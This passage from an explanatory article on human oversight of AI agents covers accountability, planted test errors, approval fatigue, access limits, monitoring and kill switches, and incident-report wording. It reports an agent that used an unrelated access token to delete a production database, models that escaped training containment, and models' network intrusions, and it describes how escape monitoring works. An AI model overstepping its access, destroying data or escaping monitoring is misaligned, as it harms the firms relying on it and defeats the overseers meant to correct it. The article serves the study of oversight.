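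The organisers advised firms to name a human accountable for every decision, and to "govern the system, not the agent" so that developers and deployers share responsibility. SmarterArticles objects that naming someone is much easier than building a working system of shared responsibility, so the named employee may become a moral crumple zone.

Interviews with 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management show how this can happen. According to SmarterArticles, Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee found that in some jobs the AI made the decision, such as refusing a loan, and the worker had to explain it to the customer. One worker said the system "kind of leaves us in the dark". The researchers chose contrasting cases and interviewed only workers, so the study doesn't show how common this is.

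British banking offers a better model. Since 2016, senior managers have been responsible for defined parts of a bank, and regulators can punish one who fails to take reasonable steps. In 2018, a botched computer migration locked many TSB customers out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022, and in 2023 they fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to properly manage the supplier handling the migration. He had the authority to demand better assurances from the supplier, and holding him responsible did not excuse the bank.

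By that standard, the furniture maker should name the manager who decides what the agent may do. The bookkeeper would be a fair choice only if they had the power to change the agent's permissions and stop it, and enough time to use that power. Bain would hold the person who authorised the agent's action accountable. That is reasonable if the person chose to authorise it, but less so if a manager told them to click "approve" 300 times a day.

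### Planting errors

To counter the boredom of looking for things that are almost never there, airport screening software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. It then tells screeners who report the item that it was a test, and tells those who don't what they missed.

There is good evidence that people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In a 2007 study, Wolfe and others found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people catch more of the rare targets afterwards.

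For the invoice agent, suppose one payment in 1,000 is a real duplicate and the firm plants a fake duplicate in every 100. The bookkeeper then encounters a duplicate about once in 91 payments. The firm can also use the planted errors to estimate d, the chance that a reviewer notices a harmful action. Real errors rarely allow this because nobody knows how many went unnoticed. If the bookkeeper catches 40 of 100 planted duplicates, d is probably between 30% and 50%. If the bookkeeper catches four of ten, d could be between about 12% and 74%, so a small firm would need a long time to get a useful estimate.

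The method tests only for the kinds of errors that somebody thought to plant. A bookkeeper who becomes good at spotting planted duplicates may still miss a forged change of bank details. The software also has to stop any planted payment that the bookkeeper approves, or the test will cost the firm money.

### Going back to manual work

Another remedy is to turn the machine off now and then. In a flight simulation published in 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people steer and manage fuel while a computer watched the engine gauges. Everyone was poor at catching the computer's failures for the first 40 minutes. Some participants then watched the gauges themselves for ten minutes. After the computer took over again, they caught significantly more of its failures than participants who had never done so. But the experiment lasted three half-hour sessions, so it can't show how often an office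 worker would need to repeat the exercise.

Manual work also preserves skills. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of them before the clinics introduced an AI detection system and in 22.4% afterwards. The patients and workload could have changed too, so the AI may not have caused all of the drop.

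The furniture maker could have the bookkeeper pay the bills by hand one day a month. This would be slower, and the bookkeeper might pay some bills twice too. Counting those double payments would be useful, because the firm can't judge whether the agent is worse than a person without knowing how often the person makes the same mistake.

### Fewer confirmations and less access

When firms run dozens of agents, asking a person to approve every action soon becomes unworkable. O'Reilly describes systems that make hundreds of decisions an hour, so the queue grows while the reviewer reads. At 300 an hour, a reviewer has 12 seconds for each. One answer is to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the last copy of a database.

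This saves attention, but people may not use that attention well. Yan's participants were no better at refusing excessive actions when they had fewer requests to consider. It may be safer to make more actions reversible, for instance by keeping deleted files for a week or holding large payments overnight. Holding payments would annoy suppliers, but it would give the bookkeeper time to notice a mistake.

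Limits on an agent's access work even when no one is paying attention. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. The company's founder said it then found an access token, a kind of password for software, "in a file completely unrelated to the task" (quoted in Aquino, 2026, *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*). A token without permission to delete live data would have prevented the loss, whatever the agent was trying to do.

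Limits can't stop an agent from misusing the access it needs. Even if the furniture maker's agent could pay only known suppliers, and no more than £5,000 a day, it could still have paid the timber merchant twice, a week apart. A rule against paying the same supplier the same amount twice in a month would have blocked the second payment, but it would also delay a genuine repeat order.

### Automatic monitoring and a fast stop

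*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) says that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors them for signs that they have escaped. If the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically. Staff can also order a halt, and a research job's model output stops within 35 seconds.

Software doesn't get bored, and the automated check in Claude Code blocked dangerous commands far more often than human testers refused them. But monitoring adds to computing costs. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

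The 35 seconds also start only when someone gives the order. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes rules under which OpenAI halts a suspicious process if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The PocketOS agent needed about nine seconds to delete the database. A fast stop can end an intrusion that lasts for hours, but a single disastrous command can only be prevented by blocking it before it runs. Stopping mechanisms can also fail, as OpenAI's did during a containment failure in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Regular practice halts would be an easy way to check that they work.

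### What European law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system with a button or something similar. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

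These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Paying a firm's suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 probably wouldn't cover the invoice agent.

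The requirement about automation bias is the weakest part. By 2010, research had found that training and instructions did not prevent this bias. Tesla's experience also suggests that reminders do little by themselves. In December 2023 the company recalled two million cars and sent them a software update with more alerts to keep drivers attentive. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that reading the accompanying notes was optional and that drivers' videos suggest the instructions were easy to ignore.

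Ben Green (2022) makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green reviewed 41 policies from around the world and concluded that people can't reliably do what most of them require. Officials defer to bad advice, or override good advice for bad reasons. The promise of a human check also makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed system and blame a front-line official later. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review the case before the system goes into use.

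This is a strong argument against untested oversight, but it doesn't show that oversight is useless. Even a reviewer who catches only 40% of double payments saves the firm money if the checks cost less than the losses they prevent. The harm comes from claiming that the reviewer catches all of them. Hardoon (2026), in *The ‘human exception’ in AI governance*, similarly complains that rules scrutinise algorithms but trust the human overseer blindly, and wants equally rigorous standards for both. Planting errors to see whether the reviewer catches them would be one way to apply those standards.

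### Writing the incident report

The wording of an incident report can undo much of this work. AIhub published an argument that "autonomous behavior" works as a final explanation that seems to account for a failure without identifying anyone responsible. According to the article, a machine that deletes a live system does so under permissions that a person defined. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, finds the same omission in official definitions of AI, which since 2019 have increasingly left out the people who build it.

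In *We don’t need to panic about AI*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) recalls a precedent from the 1960s, when firms routinely said "the computer made a mistake" until people learned to look for bad data and badly written programs. Australians recently blamed telephone companies for network failures, but an "AI agent" for a breach of the Medicare health system's security. Quiggin's history supports the idea that people see less agency in familiar machines, though it is one writer's recollection, and a failing network doesn't choose a method the way an AI agent does.

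A report on the double payment could include both the agent and the people:

> On 12 May the agent paid the timber merchant £4,000 a second time because it treated a reminder with a new reference number as a new bill. In March the finance manager had exempted payments under £5,000 from a second check. The bookkeeper could stop the agent but saw payments only after they had gone out.

Staff will report fewer mistakes if they expect to be named and punished. To address this problem, American aviation has used a confidential scheme since 1976. NASA removes names from pilots' reports, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. The furniture maker could likewise circulate a report that gives job titles instead of names, though a title would still identify someone who is the firm's only finance manager. It could keep the names in a restricted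 record in case of a dispute.

The agentive language in the example's first sentence is useful, though some critics would remove it. The developer can learn what to fix, and the bookkeeper what to watch for, from "the agent treated a reminder as a new bill" but not from "a duplicate payment occurred." If a dropped bank connection had caused the second payment, "the payment software resent the order" would be more accurate.

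Saying that an AI agent acted needn't excuse anyone. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes treating AI agents as actors with legal duties, and calls for developers to design them to refuse illegal orders. On that view, someone reporting an incident could say that the agent broke the law and then ask why its developer had built one that would.

Calling an agent an "employee" is harder to defend, because the word describes the agent's status rather than what it did. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) advise firms against it in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, citing the experiment in which the label was associated with poorer checking at some organisations.

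A report that leaves out the agent's behaviour can also mislead. As long as Anthropic mainly blamed a misconfigured network for its models' intrusions, its engineers had little reason to change how they trained the next model.
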